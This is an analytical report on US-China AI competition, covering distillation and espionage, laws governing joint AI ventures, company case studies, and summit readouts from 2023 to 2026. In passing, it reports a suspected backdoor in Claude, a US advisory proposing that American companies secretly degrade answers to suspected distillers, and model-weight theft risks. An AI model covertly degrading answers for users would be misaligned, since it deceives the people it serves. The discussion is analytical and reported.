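An employee can take a company's methods, whereas distillation yields only a model's answers. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied thousands of pages to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. His lawyers argued that the documents were hardly secret because so many Google employees could open them.

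A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, but not that the government asked for the material. The verdict is therefore little evidence of Beijing's role. The stolen documents give a good idea of what a thief might look for. They described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. China can't yet manufacture the best chips, but better software for linking large numbers of weaker ones would help it immediately.

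Other suspicions remain unproven. According to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026), Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after allegations that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, but the board said it had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised.

### What China fears

Accepting a rival's technology is also risky, because it may contain something hidden. Beijing became suspicious of Nvidia's H20 chip after members of Congress proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

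In 2026 the suspicion spread to AI models. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The word "backdoor" alone is weak evidence that Anthropic meant to spy on anyone, because although it suggests intent, an ordinary programming mistake can give an outsider the same access. The ban is a little odd, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries.

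China has better grounds to fear American hacking. In 2014, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed the agency had broken into Huawei's networks. AI could make this kind of spying much easier, and the strongest American models are already far better than K3 at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public so that hackers couldn't exploit it, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*. Americans with access to such a model can use it to find weaknesses in software that China also uses, while Chinese defenders can't. Washington could ease this fear by telling China about the flaws it finds, but then American spies would no longer be able to use them.

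The September advisory gave Chinese users a new reason to distrust American models. The three agencies suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that an innocent customer who came under suspicion would unknowingly get worse answers. A Chinese company using an American model for an honest purpose would have to wonder whether its answers had been altered.

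Americans have similar fears about Chinese products. Xiao mentions US restrictions on imports of advanced humanoid robots and connected power inverters, which link solar panels to the electricity grid.

Open-source testing software avoids some of this mutual suspicion, because engineers in both countries can read the code. A model's weights are far harder to check, since nobody can reliably find a hidden instruction among trillions of numbers. Even if the United States gave China its best model for free, Beijing might well keep it out of government offices, as it has kept foreign AI chips out of state-funded data centres.

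## Joint ventures between companies and between governments

President Trump refused in September 2026 to develop AI together with China, although none of the best-known proposals at the time involved doing so. His refusal changed little for companies, because American and Chinese rules already block most joint work on the strongest models. The two governments could waive many of these rules for a joint project, but they would still have to decide who holds the finished model, and past scientific projects provide no good precedent.

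### What Trump refused

Trump told reporters on 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington, that he "would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In a speech three days later, he added that the Chinese would "immediately gain access to things that we know that they don't know". MyJoyOnline reported that he had ruled out any sort of joint venture, but Reuters reported the speech as a refusal to govern AI together with Xi, in a story KSL published as *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

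Refusing a joint company is very different from refusing a common rule, because partners in a company see each other's methods, whereas two governments can follow the same rule without showing each other anything. Trump's argument about secrets is therefore much stronger against a joint company than against a common rule. He may have come to see it that way too, since *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that he said on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails".

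It is also unclear whose proposal he was turning down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a deal between the two presidents to keep AI under control, which he thought would fit in "a one-page document", according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a treaty to pause the development of advanced AI. Neither man was asking the two countries to build anything together.

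Elon Musk came closer when he suggested that the top companies in each country evaluate one another's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). A Chinese tester would learn what an American model can do before the public did, and might collect its answers for distillation. But the American company could keep the weights on its own servers and limit the number of questions, so testing would give away far less than a joint venture.

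Xi made the broadest appeal, telling Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as ‘very productive’*. That could include joint development, but it could equally be a complaint about chip controls, and Xi named no project. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* mentions joint research "where appropriate", as one item in a plan for regular talks about shared risks. Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, doubts that even these talks are politically possible. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the official talks to leave out technological cooperation.

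So Trump was mostly refusing something that nobody prominent had proposed. His answer still matters because it discourages American officials and companies from bringing him such a plan.

### What American law allows

An American AI company that still wants to form a joint venture with a Chinese one has to deal with three sets of American rules, which cover different things.

**Export controls** apply to the chips the venture would use and to some of the knowledge its staff would share. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Nvidia needs the same licence to show a Chinese engineer in California the design of a controlled chip as it does to send the design to Shanghai. The rule exempts US permanent residents and doesn't apply to published research.

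US export controls have a large gap for AI. The control list covers the design of advanced chips but has no general entry for methods of training a model. An American engineer could often explain such a method to a Chinese colleague without a licence, unless he knew that it would serve, for example, Chinese military intelligence. But if the partner is on the Entity List, as Z.ai has been since January 2025, even ordinary technology that falls under the export rules needs a licence.

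**Outbound-investment rules** fill part of the hole. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and the rules explicitly cover joint ventures with Chinese partners wherever the venture is located. They sort AI projects mainly by the compute used in training:

| Compute used to train the model | What the American partner must do |
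|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | Nothing, unless the intended use is sensitive |
| More than 10²³ and up to 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Treasury |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Stay out, because the investment is illegal |

The Treasury also bans ventures whose AI is meant only for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, regardless of how much compute is used to train it. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as genetic sequences, the ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

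Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so these limits would bar an American company from joining a Chinese one in training such a model today. They would have allowed a joint venture to train Kimi K2.5, which is far better than GPT-4 but took only an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, provided that the American partner reported the investment. The ban stops joint work on the largest models, but it gets weaker as engineers learn to train good models with less compute. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury about 15 months to revise its rules.

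**The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States** (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and smaller stakes in businesses with sensitive technology or data. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell. CFIUS can review a joint venture if the American partner contributes an existing business and the Chinese partner gets a share in control. It generally can't do so if the American partner only contributes technology to a new company in China.

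Congress considered closing that gap in 2018. An early version of the law that widened CFIUS's powers would have covered American companies that contribute technology to foreign joint ventures. American technology companies objected, and Congress left the matter to the export controls.

### What Chinese law allows

The Chinese partner needs approval before it begins serious negotiations if its technology is on China's list of restricted exports, which includes personalised recommendation algorithms. Officials have wide discretion over what each entry covers, so the company can't be sure in advance which of its methods it may share.

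China's rules on exporting data can also be an obstacle. A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before exporting the personal information of more than a million people, or anything that officials class as "important data". A venture that wanted to train a model on Chinese medical records or chat histories would probably have to store the data and do the training in China.

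A joint venture also needs merger approval if the companies' sales exceed certain limits. Chinese regulators can stop a deal by delaying approval, without formally rejecting it. In August 2023 the American chipmaker Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower, an Israeli chipmaker, because Chinese approval had not come in time. Neither company was Chinese, but both did business in China.

China's National Development and Reform Commission and Commerce Ministry review foreign investment for security risks, much as CFIUS does. The review covers investments in important information technology that give the foreign investor real control. Chinese officials used it in 2026 to undo an American purchase of an AI company.

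### What happened to four companies

#### AMD's chip venture

AMD, an American chip designer, lost $660 million in 2015 and badly needed cash. In 2016 it formed a joint venture with a Chinese investment company, Tianjin Haiguang, and agreed to license its new processor design for $293 million plus royalties. The partners set up two companies. AMD owned 51% of the first, which held the licence, and 30% of the second, which adapted the design and sold the processors in China under the name Hygon.

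AMD said that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments before the deal and that neither had objected. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that some Pentagon officials had tried to stop the deal, which AMD disputed. In June 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese partners and both joint companies on the Entity List, citing links to supercomputers for the Chinese military. AMD then stopped providing technology.

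By then, Hygon's engineers had the first design. They developed later processors from it, and Hygon now sells AI chips too. AMD limited the damage by keeping back its newer designs, and it was soon far ahead of what it had licensed. The case supports Trump's worry about secrets, though an old design loses value quickly when its owner keeps developing better ones. It also shows that a majority stake is poor protection, because AMD's control of the company that held the licence did not extend to what the Chinese engineers had learned.

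#### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. It is the longest-running example of American and Chinese AI researchers working for one employer, though it is not a joint venture because Microsoft owns it outright.

In 2015, four of the laboratory's researchers published a design called the residual network. Each layer computes *F*(*x*) from its input *x*, as in an ordinary network, but passes on *x* + *F*(*x*), so it only has to learn a correction to its input. This made it possible to train networks with more than a hundred layers, and today's large language models still use the idea.

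Of the four researchers, Kaiming He later moved to Facebook in the United States. Jian Sun led research at Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that the US government put on the Entity List in 2019. Xiangyu Zhang became chief scientist of StepFun, one of the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. Both countries therefore gained from the laboratory, and it is hard to say which gained more. Export controls had little bearing on these gains because the researchers published the design for anyone to use.

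Microsoft has since become more careful. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had barred the laboratory from some subjects, including facial recognition, and had left its researchers out of the small group with early access to GPT-4. A company can apparently keep such a laboratory open only by excluding it from the most valuable work.

#### TikTok's American venture

The TikTok deal is the most prominent recent joint venture between American and Chinese companies in a field close to AI. An April 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. Trump repeatedly postponed the ban while the two governments negotiated, and a new company took over the business on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, each hold 15% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law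 would have counted the new company as Chinese-controlled.

The most important asset in the deal is the algorithm that picks videos for each TikTok user. A Chinese official said in September 2025 that the deal involved licensing it. The American venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle stores that data and guards the algorithm. ByteDance still runs the advertising and online shopping. Some members of Congress doubted that this arrangement satisfied the law, which forbids cooperating with ByteDance on the algorithm.

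This deal is a poor model for building AI together because the technology already existed and came from the Chinese side, and the partners spent their effort on keeping their staff and data apart. But it shows that both governments will approve a joint company when the alternative is worse for each of them. Even with both presidents involved, approval took 21 months after the law passed.

#### Meta and Manus

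Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking a trip or analysing data. Its founders started their company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That year the American investment firm Benchmark invested in the company, and the Treasury asked whether the deal fell under the outbound investment rules. Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that it didn't, partly because Manus used other companies' models and had not trained its own.

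In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's Commerce Ministry opened a review of the deal in January. In March the Financial Times reported that two of Manus's founders could not leave China during the review. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it.

The commission gave little explanation, but Beijing may have wanted to discourage other founders from moving to Singapore and selling their companies to Americans. The order shows that a company that moves abroad is still within reach of Chinese law if its founders or its technology have ties to China. American investors considering such a deal used to worry mainly about Washington, but they now have at least as much reason to worry about Beijing.

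### What the Board of Investment can open

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the investment board could become the main route for Chinese technology into the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the board's American chair, has promised that non-sensitive Chinese investments "don't get referred to CFIUS". That would remove a serious worry for Chinese investors, who otherwise risk having to sell a factory they have already paid for.

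Combs counts AI among the obviously sensitive fields, so the promise doesn't help a joint AI company. Batteries are a borderline case. Chinese companies make the best ones, and American data centres need them for backup power. Combs suggests that a Chinese company might license its battery materials and even build a factory in the United States, but get no access to the electronics, the software or the data the batteries send back. This would slightly ease American AI companies' problems with electricity.

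Bessent's position gives the board some further influence, because his department, the Treasury, chairs CFIUS and runs the outbound-investment rules. It can therefore shape which investments count as sensitive, both into and out of the United States. But the Commerce Department issues export licences, Congress wrote the laws behind both Treasury programmes, and the board can't promise an American company that Beijing will let a purchase stand. The board may make ordinary investment easier, but a joint frontier model would require both governments to change policy.

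### A joint project between governments

Governments have more freedom than companies. The Treasury can exempt a transaction in the national interest, Commerce can grant licences, and Chinese ministries can approve whatever the leadership wants. Existing agreements would not be enough, though. When the two countries renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

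Supporters of a joint project often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European laboratory for particle physics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the phrase covers several different ideas. Such a laboratory could train frontier models, apply AI to public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study how to understand and control AI. Only the first kind would have to share out technology that could determine who wins a war or dominates a market.

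*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal, which is to give one international body the exclusive right to develop very capable AI, while member states ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race, as a complete merger does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But a joint project that left OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek free to compete with it would only add another developer to the race.

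Most detailed plans leave China out, at least at first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a partnership between the United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* starts with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and adds countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. An alternative version, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It still recommends the smaller group because it is more feasible.

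Limiting a joint project to American allies would give up much of what it could achieve, though the preference for allies is understandable. The United States is racing China, not its allies, so pooling resources with them would do little to calm Beijing and might well look like an alliance against China.

#### Who would own the weights

If China did join, the hardest question would be who gets the weights. The simplest answer is to give each country a full copy, but then the lead that Trump wants to protect would be gone, at least in models, on the day training ended.

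Another answer is to split the weights so that neither side can use them alone. A commenter on *intelsat as a model for international agi governance* suggests giving the founding members encrypted pieces. For example, if a weight is stored as the number 200, adding a random number such as 100 gives 300, and subtracting 256 (the number of values a byte can take) leaves 44. One country stores 100 and the other stores 44. Neither number is useful by itself, but subtracting 100 from 44 and adding 256 gives back 200. For a model the size of Kimi K3, each country would hold 2.8 terabytes of data that looks random.

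This protects a model in storage but not in use. The chips need the complete weights to run the model, so someone has to bring the pieces together in a data centre. Whoever controls the building could then try to copy the weights. Some chips can keep their memory encrypted while they work, but Nvidia makes the best of these, so Beijing would have to trust an American company's chips with a very valuable model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls even the secure transfer of weights "an extremely challenging problem".

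#### Where the chips would stand

The country that hosts the data centre can seize it in a crisis. A neutral host such as Switzerland would reduce this danger, but the centre would still depend on American-designed chips made in Taiwan, and the US government could cut off the supply.

The partners could instead spread the training over data centres in both countries. In the usual method, each site holds a full copy of the model, trains it on different data and regularly exchanges adjustments with the other, so both countries would have the weights throughout. Engineers could also put the first half of the layers in one country and the second half in the other. Neither country would then hold the whole model, but the results of every step would have to cross the Pacific and the corrections come back, which would slow training badly. A country with half the network could also try to train the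 missing half on its own, probably for much less than the cost of starting again.

Security would be a constant problem for a joint project, wherever its chips were located. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that, without help from its own government, a company may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing its model weights. In a joint project, the state most capable of stealing the weights would already have access to the facility.

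#### Who could leave, and with what

Splitting a model's weights between the partners can't stop one of them from leaving with what its engineers have learned. The partner with fewer secrets at the start has more to gain from learning the other's methods and leaving. The United States would therefore want a long notice period or a heavy penalty for withdrawal, but no court could enforce either against China.

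A partner that left the venture would lose access to the chips if they were in the other country, which gives the host some leverage. This might deter China from leaving, since good chips are what it lacks most, but it would also be Beijing's reason to refuse a data centre on American soil.

### What CERN, ITER, the space station and the Baruch Plan teach

**CERN** shows that governments can share a laboratory for decades if they all get the results, though neither the United States nor China is a member. Its founding treaty of 1953 forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. The same openness would make a shared frontier AI laboratory dangerous, because a published frontier model would be available to terrorists as well as to both governments. Particle physics also has few customers, so nobody at CERN had to share a product that companies in the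 member states were already selling for billions. CERN is a better model for research on controlling AI, where publication is mostly an advantage.

**ITER**, the experimental fusion reactor, is the only one of these projects in which both the United States and China are full members. Each member builds parts of the reactor at home, and all of them share the knowledge, although the European Union pays almost half the cost and most of the others about an eleventh each. No member could leave during the first ten years, and one that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. So the two countries can run an expensive scientific project together. But when they signed the agreement in 2006, commercial fusion power was decades away, so neither lost much by sharing knowledge with a rival. AI models, by contrast, become obsolete within a year. Work on a model is also harder to divide, because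 it comes out of a single training run, whereas different countries can make a reactor's magnets, pumps and walls separately.

The International Space Station is a better example of how to work with a rival without sharing everything. The American and Russian agencies own their own modules. Under their agreement, they are expected to share the technical data needed to make the parts fit together, and they can protect the rest. For years each side also needed the other, because Russian engines kept the station in orbit and American solar panels supplied much of the power. Any partner can leave with a year's notice.

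There is no obvious way to divide an AI model into modules, as the partners did with the International Space Station. The politics differed too. Russia joined the station in the 1990s with a shrinking space programme, and Washington was partly paying to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for other countries. China today is a rising competitor, and the United States has treated it as one in space. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on cooperation with China unless it gets special permission. China responded by building its own station.

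**The Baruch Plan** comes closest to MAGIC. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed before inspections began. It also feared that America's friends would have a majority on the authority. The plan failed within months, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

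The same quarrel over who goes first would be likely in AI. The leader wants controls in place before it shares anything, and the follower suspects that the controls will keep it behind for good. AI would also be harder to inspect than mines and uranium plants, because the methods for training it are spread over dozens of companies and thousands of published papers. Negotiating would be easier in one respect, because China is only months behind in models and could negotiate more nearly as an equal than the Soviet Union, which had no bomb in 1946.

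In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought prefers another precedent, **Intelsat**, but does not claim that a multilateral project is the right approach. The United States and other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with about 61% of the ownership and let its share fall as more countries joined. Intelsat got allies to support one system under American leadership, but the main rival, the Soviet Union, stayed out and created its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China joined Intelsat in 1977, when it was not competing with American satellite companies.

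### Two projects compared

To see the effect of all these rules, suppose an American company and a Chinese company, neither on the Entity List, are considering two projects in Germany. In the first, they form a joint company and train a model with as much compute as GPT-5, an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would take about 21,000 H200 chips three months at 40% of their top speed. In the second, they sign a research contract, without forming a joint company, to write tests for whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop. They publish the tests, and each company runs them on its own models.

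| Rule | Joint training run | Joint test methods |
|---|---|---|
| US licence for chips | Required, at about 28 times the November limit | Not required for a few hundred chips |
| US control of know-how | Licence for any controlled chip technology | None for published methods |
| US outbound investment | Illegal, at more than six times the limit | Does not apply without an investment |
| CFIUS | Applies if the venture takes over an American business | Does not apply |
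| China's technology-export list | Licence likely for some of the Chinese partner's methods | Licence unlikely |
| China's data rules | Assessment if the Chinese partner sends sensitive data | Little to assess |
| China's merger review | Probably required for two large companies | Does not apply |

The outbound rule blocks the training run, whatever the other officials decide. The companies could ask the Treasury for an exemption, but after Trump's remarks they would be very unlikely to get one.

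Almost all the rules allow the joint tests, mainly because the partners form no joint company, share no model weights and exchange only what they intend to publish. The subject of the tests also matters. If the partners tested for hacking ability instead, their models might find unknown flaws in real software. Chinese rules in force since 2021 forbid sharing such flaws with foreigners before they become public, except with the software's maker, so the Chinese company would have to withhold the most important results.

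A project on test methods is therefore possible under today's rules, and Trump's objection about secrets hardly applies to it. Its weakness is that each company tests its own models, so each partner would have to take the other's results on trust.

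## What the leaders agreed on AI at their summits, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Four AI commitments appear in both governments' written accounts: to hold official talks, to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to develop military AI prudently, and to set up an incident channel. All other AI promises appear in only one government's account or only in remarks to reporters.

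The presidents did not sign a joint document on AI at any of these meetings. Each government published its own account, called a readout, and chose what to include. A promise is most reliable when it appears in both readouts in nearly the same words, because officials must have negotiated the wording. If only one government publishes a promise, the other can let it lapse without publicly breaking its word. A remark on television is even less reliable, since the speaker may be exaggerating what he heard.

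| Meeting | What put AI on the agenda | American text | Chinese text | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 15 November 2023 | ChatGPT and a summit on AI safety in Britain | Government talks on the risks of advanced AI | AI as one of several subjects for cooperation | One round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Nuclear weapons and military AI | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Almost the same words | No more official AI talks until 2026 |
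| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Chips, as part of a trade war | No commitment on AI | Xi names AI as a promising field for cooperation | A trade truce, then licences for H200 chips |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Hacking by AI, above all Anthropic's Mythos | No mention of AI | A dialogue between the two governments | A first session in September |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Risks of frontier models and theft of American methods | An "SI" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | New American limits on rented chips in November |
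| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | The new dialogue and military AI | Nothing in writing on military AI, only spoken remarks | Xi calls for coordination and human control | Trump promises "joint guardrails" without details |

### Biden and Xi

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, two weeks after China, the United States and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The White House wrote that the presidents had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between their governments (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, 2023). The Chinese statement was vaguer, listing AI with subjects such as drug control on which the two governments should cooperate through existing or new channels, without limiting talks on AI to its risks.

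Huang and colleagues advised the American side to aim for exchanges of good practice before binding agreements, because each country's own regulations would do more to change how companies build AI. They also warned that several Chinese agencies wanted to lead on AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Britain, but the Foreign Ministry led at the talks in Geneva.

When Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Trump had won the presidential election and Biden had two months left in office, but the meeting produced the firmest text on AI so far. Both readouts state that the presidents affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the two countries should develop military AI prudently. They also mention that each country had backed the other's UN resolution on AI that year. The promise on nuclear weapons was easy to make because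 neither government had announced any plan to hand nuclear decisions to a machine.

The official AI talks did not resume after Trump replaced Biden in January 2025. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety.

### Busan

Trump and Xi met at an air base in Busan, South Korea, to calm a trade war. AI mattered mainly because of chips. Trump had suggested beforehand that he might discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, but he told reporters afterwards that he hadn't.

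The American fact sheet covered tariffs, fentanyl, soybeans and rare earths but contained no commitment on AI. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Police and health officials can work together on most of those without giving away anything valuable. Beijing seems to have been offering similar cooperation on AI when Washington showed little interest.

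### How Mythos changed the agenda

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks. The company gave it only to selected organisations at first, most of them American, so they could repair their systems before others had such a tool. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the chairman of the Federal Reserve, within days called the heads of large American banks to a meeting about it. That may be one reason Bessent became the administration's main spokesman on AI talks with China.

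Mythos showed that a lead over China would not protect American banks and hospitals for long. If the usual lag of four to eight months held for hacking ability, a Chinese developer could publish the weights of an equally capable model between August and December 2026, and criminals anywhere could download it. Export controls on chips can delay such a model but can't stop anyone from downloading it once it is published. Only Beijing can tell Chinese companies what to test and what to withhold, so Washington had a reason to talk to Beijing. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from "non-state actors" fits this concern.

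Beijing worried more about American spies using the original model than about a copy of it. Talks offered Beijing a chance to learn what the model could do and how Washington meant to use it.

The evidence that Mythos brought the two governments together is mostly its timing and Bessent's remarks, since neither government named the model in its announcements about the Beijing summit. Mythos probably changed minds more in Washington than in Beijing, because Xi had already offered in Busan to cooperate on AI, five months before Anthropic announced the model.

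The model did not make relations friendlier. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a series of quarrels before the visit, including the White House memo on distillation. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed in Beijing, federal prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of acting as a Chinese agent.

### A dialogue that only Beijing announced

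The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. Published on 17 May, it lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm products and renewed licences for more than 400 American beef plants. It also covers Iran, North Korea and the new boards for trade and investment.

Two days later, a journalist asked about AI at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's daily briefing. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had constructive exchanges on the subject and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda and didn't name the agencies that would take part.

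The two accounts are consistent, because Bessent was already talking about the dialogue in public and the White House only left it off its list of achievements. The fact sheet's title promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry", and talks about AI risks don't help those groups sell anything. Mentioning the dialogue would also have fit poorly with Trump's promise to beat China in AI.

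Such omissions are common. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* finds that the first American readout of the summit left out Taiwan, Xi's top priority, while the Chinese readouts played down Iran, one of Trump's priorities. Each government publishes what it wants its own public to hear. A readout that omits AI is therefore weak evidence that the leaders failed to agree on it.

The silence may still have delayed the talks, because an agreement that one side hasn't published gives its officials no deadline. Reuters reported only on 21 July that the governments were planning the talks, according to Asia Times (2026), and the first session took place in September. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. The American specialists DigiChina consulted were less sure the new channels would achieve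 much, and the slow start suggests their caution was sensible.

### "SI" against "AI" in Washington

By September, both governments wanted something to announce. Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were at the top of the agenda. Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing ground after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. That explanation flatters Beijing, and Washington was worried about hacking before those partnerships. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

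This time the American and Chinese texts largely match. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry followed with eight points on 26 September. Both texts announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another round around November and a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a single page and light on detail. The Chinese statement also includes a plan for a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces. Neither text makes clear which incidents a government would have to report.

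The presidents' most visible disagreement was over terminology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced that they had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump claimed less in his own social media post, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, which he called "far more accurate and important".

The Chinese Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint, it said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", but it kept using "artificial intelligence" in the same statement. It suggested that all parties continue to discuss the question as the technology develops. The ministry thus politely avoided both accepting Trump's term and embarrassing him.

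Beijing then handled the problem with a compromise that let each president keep his own term in the Chinese texts. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能* (2026) summarises Beijing's account of the talks on 24 September. In that account, Trump and Xi both speak of *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. In the November readout, Xi still uses that term, but Trump speaks of *chaoji zhineng*, "super intelligence".

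The difference does little harm as long as American officials use "SI" for all AI. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, which doesn't exist yet. A later administration could read a promise to report "SI incidents" in that narrow sense and decide that the promise doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model. A shared definition of an incident would remove that risk, whatever the two governments call the technology.

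Xi went further than the agreed points in his own remarks. Sputnik reports that he wanted the two countries to prevent the misuse of AI together and keep the technology under human control. It also reports that Trump agreed that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Trump's refusal on 26 September to "integrate" American and Chinese AI does not contradict that position, because governments can discuss risks without building anything together.

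### What Trump and Bessent brought back from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Despite the warm welcome, the meeting did not produce a longer text on AI.

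The fullest official account of the meeting is the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by 杨 and 王 (2026), two reporters from the state news agency Xinhua. Xi mentions AI in one sentence at the very end of his remarks, after drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telecom fraud. He says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. Trump asks for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the "constructive strategic stability" that Xi had proposed in May.

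杨 and 王 report no agreement on military AI. Bessent told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's wording also varied within the interview. The Straits Times quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "no major military operation". The second version would leave far more decisions to machines.

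The leaders were able to put a promise in writing that day. Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a declaration in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes. Perhaps American and Chinese officials ran out of time to settle the wording on military AI, or perhaps one government didn't want to be held to it. Either way, the understanding is less firm than the sentence from Lima, which both governments published.

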